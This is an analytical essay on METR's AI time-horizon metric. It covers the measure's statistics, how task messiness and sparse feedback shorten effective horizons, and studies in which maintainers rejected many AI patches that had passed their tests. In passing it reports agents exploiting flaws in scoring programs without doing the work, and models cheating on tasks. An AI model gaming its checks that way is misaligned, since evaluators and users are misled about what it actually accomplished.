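# Messiness, ambiguity and sparse feedback: what AI time horizons leave out

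## What does an AI time horizon measure?

An AI time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. An AI agent is a model with tools and a control loop that let it carry out tasks in many steps. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a statistical fit predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Their chart of horizons against model release dates shows exponential growth and has spread far outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua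 Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

Most of the tasks behind the chart are software tasks with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Much paid work has vague instructions and no such check. Weeks may pass before anyone can tell whether the work is going well, and other people keep changing things in the meantime. Time horizons may be considerably shorter on such work, and estimating how much shorter requires knowing how they are measured.

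The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours, as people often assume. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes its figures, reports that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

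### Timing people, running agents, fitting a curve

METR first pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to make timed attempts at each task. For the 2025 paper they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Most had attended leading universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. This excludes the failed attempts, which were nearly half of those on tasks longer than a minute or so, where only 286 of 558 succeeded. For 21 tasks Kwa and colleagues had no usable human times and relied on researchers' estimates.

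Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. A program scores every attempt, and METR reduces the score to pass or fail, with the bar set at a level that represents human performance. Finally METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other two quantities, h and β, are fitted for each agent. The 50% time horizon is h, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The steepness of the curve is β, which sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With this fit, GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from early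 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

The formula does not explain why agents fail on long tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the same method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape and the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

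### Why the tasks are tidy

The first version of the benchmark had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. A new set, Software Atomic Actions, added 66 single steps of 30 seconds or less, because older models couldn't complete longer tasks. In one of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, an agent picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the agent must make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

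METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 under the name Time Horizon 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists 228 tasks in the new suite, made up of 157 HCAST tasks, five RE-Bench environments and the same 66 short actions as before. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. A further revision in November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

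Up to that revision, METR required every task to be self-contained so that the agent and the baseliner could be compared fairly. Real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a code base, and a task that depended on these would measure who happened to have them. METR therefore puts both in the position of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Self-containment also prevents a bundle of short tasks from counting as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. METR wants work that nobody can trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

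The reason for automatic scoring, meaning grading by a program such as a set of software tests, is more practical. Fitting the curve requires a clear pass or fail for each run, and one evaluation involves roughly a thousand runs, too many for people to read carefully while keeping pace with new models. People still have to check some of them, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program without doing the job.

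The commentator Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanically scored benchmarks select for cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science. METR's own page similarly describes its tasks as much cleaner than most economically valuable work.

### Turning a lower success rate into a shorter horizon

Studies of messier work usually report success rates and seldom report horizons. The logistic formula supplies an exchange rate between the two.

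Suppose an agent succeeds on half of the tidy tasks of length h, but on only 20% of the messy tasks of the same length. Call the horizon it would show on the messy kind its effective horizon, h′. With logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of task length, the formula gives

0.2 = σ(β(log₂ h′ − log₂ h))

To undo σ, take the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for p = 0.2 comes to −1.39. Hence

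log₂ h − log₂ h′ = 1.39/β

A typical β on this scale is about 0.6. The effective horizon is then 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the horizon on tidy benchmark tasks, or about five times shorter. The discount is the tidy-task horizon divided by the effective horizon. When the success rate falls from any p to a lower q, the number of doublings lost is the difference between their log-odds, divided by β.

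METR's figures provide a check on this arithmetic. An agent's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are +1.39, so by the same arithmetic the 80% horizon should also be 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five, shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a β between 0.69 and 0.54. The table gives the discount at both ends of that range for an agent that succeeds half the time on tidy tasks of the same length.

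| Success on messy tasks | Discount if β = 0.69 | Discount if β = 0.6 | Discount if β = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| 5% | 19 | 30 | 45 |

At the bottom of the table, the choice of β matters a great deal, and a difference of a few percentage points in the success rate changes the discount by a factor of two or more. A study in which agents almost never succeed therefore supports only a rough estimate of their time horizons.

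The check is also weaker than it looks, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit its upper and lower ends separately. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that its 80% horizons are therefore not fully independent of its 50% ones. The agreement confirms the value of β but not that real success rates follow the curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, estimates that METR overstates the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability. If so, the true curve is flatter than METR's, and a given fall in success means a larger discount than the table shows.

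The rule also assumes that messiness acts like extra length, shifting the whole curve to the left. Messiness could instead cap the success rate. An agent that never guesses an unstated requirement may fail the five-minute version of a task as surely as the five-hour version, and a shorter horizon would not describe that failure.

### Horizons in late 2026

By early 2026 the best agents were exceeding the range that METR's task suite could measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were estimates. In May METR warned that it considers any reading above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

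The longer tasks added in November 2026 were meant to restore some of the range over which time horizons can be measured. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026) gives its main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, drawing on a report in The Information. He writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people on tasks that call for judgment.

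A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is nearly twice as fast as the trend in the original paper, which was 207 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240). The 2024 models alone already suggested a doubling time of 143 days. At the newer pace, a fivefold discount on time horizons amounts to a delay of a little over eight months, provided the discount stays the same as horizons grow.

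### How much of a discount could be error?

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so the topics that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results at that length.

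Two reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 examine the human times. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and fitted a spline instead, which is a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy scores when they tested it on held-out families of tasks, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

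The line is nearly straight over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. For models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

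A tenfold discount may reflect only a slight loss of ability if messiness cuts an agent's horizon from 30 minutes to three, but it reflects a real loss if the drop is from five hours to 30 minutes. A single β averages over the flat stretch and the steeper ones, so the conversion table understates discounts inside the flat stretch and overstates them elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than 30 hours could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

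The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, is by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between baseliners would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, which might alter the doubling time.

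How much this matters for a discount depends on where its two horizons come from. If people regrade the same runs that a program has already scored, the tasks and human times are identical on both sides, so most of the error cancels. If the messy horizon comes from another suite, timed with other people, none of the error cancels, and a discount of two could easily be noise. In a bad case, the uncertainty over task choice and the error in human times would combine to a factor of between four and five. A discount of ten between suites therefore gives some evidence about messiness, but a discount of two gives very little.

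### What makes work messy

"Messiness" refers to the features that separate real work from tidy benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 of them, most of which fall under four ideas.

A task is underspecified when its instructions omit information needed to do it as the requester wants. For example, a request to shorten a report is underspecified if it doesn't say who will read the result. An agent that could write any version may still deliver the wrong one. Feedback is sparse when the agent gets little information during the work about whether it is going well, or when that information is late, ambiguous or hard to get. An environment is dynamic when it changes while the agent works, because of events or other people's actions, as in a negotiation. Automatic scoring is missing when no program can check whether the result is good. A person then has to judge whether the work as a whole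 is usable, which is called holistic scoring.

Writers on the subject often use "unverifiable" for several of these without distinguishing them. The score can be missing at any of three points, and the consequences depend on which.

Feedback can be missing in training. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that answers in these fields suit this kind of training because they are easy to check automatically, and that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. Choosing a new research direction, for example, is hard to check because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

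Some tasks also provide no score while the work is under way. A programmer who can run a test suite every few minutes finds out about a mistake much sooner than someone planning a five-year study. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they noticed that agents struggled where feedback loops were unclear or where the agents had to seek out relevant information.

Some tasks have no automatic score, so people have to judge the result. This is mainly a problem for the evaluator. An agent might write excellent policy advice, but METR's method would not produce a time horizon for it until people had read and graded it.

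The three do not always occur together. A software change can have tests at every step and still need a maintainer's approval at the end, while a long mathematical proof may have an exact check at the end but few signs along the way that the approach will work. A low success rate on "unverifiable" tasks could therefore come from too little practice in training, a lack of feedback during the task, or stricter grading of the same output. Better training signals might fix the first problem, but they would not fix a test suite that passes work its users would reject.

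## Do agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length?

Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length in METR's 2025 data, with a success rate about eight percentage points lower for each additional messy feature. But these tasks were only mildly messy, and newer models have since overtaken the agents tested. In 2026 a researcher looked for features that make METR's tasks hard for newer models and found almost none.

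### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than their own tasks and to affect agents' performance. The table groups them by how they affect the worker, human or AI.

| What the worker faces | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what counts as success | Scoring that is not purely automatic; scoring rules left partly unstated; unstated requirements for a useful result | The request is for a good small AI model. One that needs a minute for each fragment of a word would meet the stated targets and be useless |
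| Difficulty telling what is going on | No supplied way to check an answer; a need to seek out information; unclear cause and effect | A computer system slows down from time to time, and the worker can't tell whether their own change is to blame |
| Costly mistakes | A limited resource; a state that is hard to reset; early mistakes that permanently lower the score | The worker has a fixed number of guesses |
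| Other actors and changing surroundings | A dynamic environment; real-time coordination; opponents who exploit weak play | The worker must run several training runs at once |
| Unfamiliar or unsimplified work | A novel situation; a real-life source; a need to modify oneself; a need to improve oneself | The worker must build a text predictor without using division or exponentiation |

Some of the definitions are strict. A task has the early-mistakes feature only if a rater thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a fairly weak practitioner would permanently lower their best possible score in the first half of the work. Watching a single training run does not count as real-time coordination. An unstated requirement counts only if the scoring checks for it.

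Features that make a task messy often occur together. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when every probe used up a limited resource, so they had to seek information and conserve the resource at the same time. Agents were poor at seeking information even when it didn't use up a resource. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed how it worked and opened the manual only after an error.

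Two contractors and one researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, leaving out the very short actions. A task's messiness score is the number of features present, so having an opponent who punishes each weak move adds one point, the same as being drawn from real life.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15, depending on the details, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

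### The size of the effect

Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a plain comparison of success rates would mix the two. Kwa and colleagues instead asked how far agents fell short of what a task's length would predict. For each task they calculated an excess success rate:

excess success rate = observed success rate − success rate predicted from length

If task length predicts a 55% success rate and agents succeed 40% of the time, the excess is −15 percentage points. A linear regression of the excess on the messiness score gave a slope of −0.081, so each additional point of messiness went with a drop of 8.1 percentage points in success rate relative to what length alone would predict.

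If agents succeed half the time on a task with a messiness score of three, the regression predicts a success rate of 50 − 3 × 8.1, or about 26%, on a task of the same length with a score of six. With a logistic slope β of 0.6, that fall is equivalent to dividing the time horizon by a little over three.

This example treats the excess as a simple difference, as the caption to the paper's messiness chart does. In another appendix, Kwa and colleagues divide that difference by the predicted rate. If b referred to that ratio, success on the second task would fall only to about 38%, and the discount would be 1.8. The simple difference, which gives a larger discount, is the better reading because the caption describes this regression.

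The regression had an R² of 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks. Much of the rest may be noise, but not all of it, because agents tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. Tasks evidently have properties besides messiness that make them easier or harder for AI models in general.

One reason to suspect that the slope of eight points is too steep is that Kwa and colleagues chose messiness features they thought would trouble the models of the day. They warn that this probably exaggerates the link between messiness and performance. For the same reason, they expect the messiness score to work less well for models released long before or after their analysis, which would include every leading model in late 2026.

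The other reason is that the suite had very few short, messy tasks, so separating the effect of messiness from that of length depends heavily on the fitted curve. If the curve overestimates success on long tasks, messy tasks will seem harder than their length predicts even if messiness has no effect. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise steadily with length, which makes such an error plausible.

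The slope also cannot hold far beyond the tasks that produced it. If agents again succeed half the time at a score of three, extending the line gives a success rate of about 1% at a score of nine, the low end for a research paper, and an impossible −47% at a score of 15. Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough description of the effect, and the suite contains no tasks that would show where it stops being straight.

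Several of the features were rare or absent. A program scored every task, and no task involved other autonomous agents. Very few tasks penalized a single mistake, and the environment usually changed only when the agent changed it. The average of eight points per feature is therefore weak evidence about the effects of other agents, changing environments or irreversible errors, even if it describes the common features well.

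### Did agents improve more slowly on messy tasks?

A fixed handicap on messy work would matter less for forecasts than slower progress would. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and assuming that horizons double every 218 days. At that rate, agents would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

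They therefore divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier half and tracked the success rate in each over time. Agents did worse on the messier half throughout. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier half showed no sign of a plateau or much slower improvement.

The same gain in percentage points can correspond to different gains in horizon. With β at 0.6, a rise in success rate from 10% to 50% corresponds to 3.7 doublings of the horizon, while a rise from 30% to 70% corresponds to 2.8. Agents started lower on the messier half, so equal gains in points could even mean that their horizons there were catching up. With so few models and tasks, the safest reading is that METR found no slowdown on mildly messy software work among models up to OpenAI's o3.

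### Which result deserved the headline?

In *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong chart. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and METR had presented the messiness features as differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. Witkin therefore sees a strong case for making performance on the messier half the main result, and thinks the benchmark would have had far less influence if METR had done so.

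The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the messier half also tends to contain the longer tasks, so agents would do worse on it even if messiness made no difference. Length must explain a good deal of the low figure, since the success rate on the shorter messy tasks rose by 40 points and so must have ended at 40% or more. The regression is better evidence on messiness because it accounts for length, though imperfectly. Witkin's criticism of the presentation is stronger, because someone who sees only the famous chart learns nothing about the gap between tidy and messy tasks.

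Witkin considers the lack of realism less serious than two other problems. The first is that models may have seen the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the benchmark. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. Memorised answers would raise success rates on only some tasks. If the public tasks were also the less messy ones, memorisation would explain part of the apparent effect of messiness.

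The second problem is that the human times may be unreliable. By Witkin's estimate, METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people recruited through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most had a financial reason to go slowly. If the human times are too long, the horizons are too. Witkin suspects that the error also affects the trend, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, horizons would be growing more slowly than METR's chart shows.

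METR did not comment before the article appeared. In METR's note of 22 January, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, responds to critics without naming Witkin. He concedes much of the argument about realism, noting that real tasks can be messier, less well defined and more dependent on context than METR's, among other differences. He also writes that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an agent, because some work that is hard to check is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

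Kwa still defends the trend. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so he argues that even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the doubling time. If specialists would finish the longest tasks five times faster than METR's baseliners did, but the shortest ones no faster, the range would shrink by 2.3 doublings. The doubling time would then rise from 207 days to about 250, a noticeable change that leaves most of the growth intact. Kwa does accept a narrower version of the worry, which he credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. No humans have attempted most of the longer tasks, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

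Kwa still defends the time horizon as an intuitive measure of AI ability compared with people, and as a way to estimate how fast AI is improving at software and research tasks. He considers the most important numbers to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030. Because tasks and human attempts were so expensive, METR gathered only as much data as those conclusions needed, which left too little for "some secondary and subset analyses", though Kwa does not say which ones. Such a shortage would weaken any analysis that divides an already small set of tasks by both messiness and length.

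### Are METR's tasks messy enough to tell?

The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, published on LessWrong in 2025, raises the deeper objection that benchmarks with automatic tests may favour the skills AI models are best at, and so overstate their ability on everything else. To write an automatic test for a problem, someone must already know precisely what would count as a solution, and they can often measure partial progress towards it too. The essay suggests that such problems are easier on average because their solutions tend to lie closer to what people already know, though famous open problems in mathematics are exceptions. Developers can also train models directly on anything that has a clear test.

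Kwa comes close to agreeing in the note for METR. He writes that METR would have to build gradable tasks more realistic than those the AI companies train on to avoid overstating real-world performance, and that building them is hard.

Commenters on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* discussed whether the messiness analysis answers this objection. One thought it was relevant but far from conclusive, since METR "just don't have very messy tasks". Another pointed out that messiness lowered success at any given time without visibly changing the rate of improvement. The first replied that the level of success was what mattered, because people want to know when AI systems will be able to invent new science or take over the world, and a trend on mild software tasks gives little idea of how far those abilities lag behind.

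The essay's author also questioned whether the 16 features represent real problems, which often take new ideas to solve. METR includes novelty in its list, but defines a novel situation as one with an unusual constraint or property that makes the task much harder or less routine. Building a language model without division fits that definition. No task in the suite resembles working out which question a research field should ask next, which involves a different kind of novelty.

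In the 2025 results, agents' success on tasks with several messy features rose substantially over two years. The results are therefore strongest as evidence against the claim that agents improve only on perfectly tidy tasks. They don't show whether progress continues at messiness scores of nine to 15, because METR had no tasks in that range.

### A search for the features that matter

METR's regression used a total messiness score, so it could not show which features make tasks harder for agents. In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to identify them. The study tested several explanations, including the popular view that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

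The researcher placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools an agent would have. GPT-5.4 explored the task and graded it on about 25 yes-or-no factors. These included whether an agent could easily check its exact score, whether it could recover from any mistake, whether the task resembled material that models train on, and whether known approaches were enough to solve it.

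The outcome measure was similar to METR's excess success rate. For each task, the researcher measured how far a model's success rate departed from the rate its own time-horizon curve predicted, then averaged this over four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). To guard against picking out chance results, the researcher named the three most promising factors and a longer list worth testing before running the full analysis.

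None of the three was clearly linked to difficulty. Their effects were small, with wide confidence intervals, and one was the opposite of what was expected. On the longer list, only one factor had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Tasks that known approaches could solve were easier for AI relative to their length, but this effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

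The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and blames the null result mostly on the test. The suite contains only automatically graded technical tasks, so it may miss the important contrasts. GPT-5.4 graded without seeing model solutions, and yes-or-no answers are crude. Some human times are doubtful, and a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have done honestly. The factors may also overlap in ways that testing them one at a time cannot separate. After reading many transcripts, the researcher's best guess is that agents do well when a task resembles their training, or when they can improve a solution in small steps against some measure of success.

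How much could a narrow set of tasks hide? Suppose messiness and excess success have a correlation of size r across all work, and the spread of messiness in the suite is a fraction u of its spread across all work. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the suite shrinks to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the suite covers a third of the full spread, the correlation within the suite, r′, is only 0.31. Messiness would then account for about half of the variation across all work but only a tenth of it within the suite. The effect of a yes-or-no factor that nearly every task shares is even harder to detect. For example, if a program scores every task, comparing tasks within the suite can't show how agents do when a person has to judge the result.

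The small number of tasks also makes the effect of any single factor hard to detect. If 160 tasks have excess success rates with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a factor is present in 32 of the tasks, the difference in average rate between tasks with and without the factor has a standard error of 30 × √(1/32 + 1/128), or about six points. A real effect of eight points, the size METR found per feature in 2025, would usually be hard to distinguish from noise. The effect of a total score is easier to detect because it combines many small effects, so the 2026 result does not contradict the earlier regression.

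The newer models were also close to the limit of what the suite can measure. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should succeed on about 90% of one-hour tasks and 98% of ten-minute ones. On most tasks an agent can barely do better than expected, so the evidence comes from a small number of surprising failures.

Kwa and colleagues also took a single task and made it messier. In the task, the worker searches a set of folders for a fact in a research report. They replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the instructions. Baseliners took more than twice as long, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report". The agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely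 and found the right file more often.

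## How much passing work would a person accept?

METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written code that had already passed its tests, and they rejected more than half of it. After METR adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, the share was still close to half. By the conversion rule, horizons for work that people would accept are then about a third as long as those for work that passes tests. The agents in that study date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt at each task. Newer agents do much better, but even the best fails at more than half of whole freelance projects.

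### What tests leave unchecked

People propose changes to a software project as patches, also called pull requests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. An automated test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with those expected, so it covers only behaviour that someone thought to test. Maintainers also look for documentation, tests of the new code and a style that fits the rest of the project, because other people will have to work on that code later.

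*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same message either way, but if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would end up there. For this reason, the patch fails the maintainer's criteria even though it behaves correctly.

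Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change. Such tests may reject another solution that works just as well.

### Eighteen tasks and four passing patches

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic and holistic scoring on 18 real requests for fixes or features from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted each task without seeing the tests. It passed the tests 38% of the time (95% interval: ±19 percentage points). That is close to what its one-hour horizon on METR's usual tasks would suggest, so the tests for the new tasks were not unusually hard to pass.

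METR staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could merge without substantial extra work. But 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests, so only four bear on how much passing work people would accept. If the true acceptance rate were 40%, all four would still be rejected about one time in eight.

None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work properly despite passing. Documentation and formatting faults were about as common in the patches that failed the tests, so patches with working code did not seem more likely to be well documented or formatted.

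METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, and at least 15 minutes for each one. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and high standards, and a small project might have accepted some of the patches as they were. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may also have been a poor choice. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, called it perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want.

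### What the maintainers decided

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses by using more models, more tasks and real maintainers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 of the issues. They decided whether they would merge each patch and, if not, gave their main reason.

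The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI models. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Across the five models, agents passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts. Maintainers would merge about 21%, which is 35 percentage points lower. After the adjustment, they would merge about 32%, which is 24 points lower than the pass rate. Maintainers therefore accepted a little over a third of the passing patches, or a little over half after the adjustment.

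Treating the five models as one agent, the conversion rule turns the adjusted fall from 56% to 32% into a discount. The log-odds of 56% are 0.24 and those of 32% are −0.75, so with β at 0.6

log₂ h − log₂ h′ = (0.24 + 0.75)/0.6 ≈ 1.7

A loss of 1.7 doublings makes the effective horizon about three times shorter. Without the adjustment, the success rate falls to 21% and the effective horizon becomes about six times shorter.

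METR also fitted horizons directly, once to the test results and once to the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Approximate discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 7 |

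The typical discount in the table is between six and seven, close to the unadjusted result from the conversion rule. METR doesn't describe adjusting these horizons for strict reviewers, so a good part of the sevenfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably reflects standards that merged human code didn't always meet either. A discount of about three is a better estimate of the agents' own shortfall.

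Most of the error in the human times cancels here, but the ratios for single models are still uncertain. SWE-bench gives each task's length only as a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most of the lengths are similar. Estimating a two-minute horizon means extending the curve far beyond the data, so GPT-5's discount of 20 could easily be far off.

The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test pass rate.

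### Is the comparison fair to agents?

The reviewers rejected a third of the human-written code that their own projects had once merged, so they were evidently applying personal standards. That alone can't explain the gap, because the same reviewers accepted human patches much more often. But the 68% baseline for human patches comes from only 47 patches, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The acceptance rate for passing AI patches, relative to that baseline, would then be roughly 70% at the low end of the range and 45% at the high end. METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

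Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When every patch that reached that level is counted as a success, agents' scores are still roughly half their scores on the tests, which suggests that disagreement over finishing touches doesn't explain most of the gap.

The human control is flawed in a different way, because its 47 patches were final versions that their authors could have improved in response to reviewers' comments before merging. The agents submitted once and got no comments. A fair control would use people's first drafts, and the gap would probably be smaller. In some respects, though, the review favoured the agents. For example, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing patches had in the 2025 study.

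For these reasons, METR does not claim that agents can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

How much a rejection matters also depends on whether someone is available to fix the patch. In the 2025 study, fixing a passing patch would have taken about a third as long as the average task took its original developer. A developer could save a lot of time by starting from the agent's patch, though they would first have to read it and find out what is wrong. Counting the patch as a complete failure understates its value to them.

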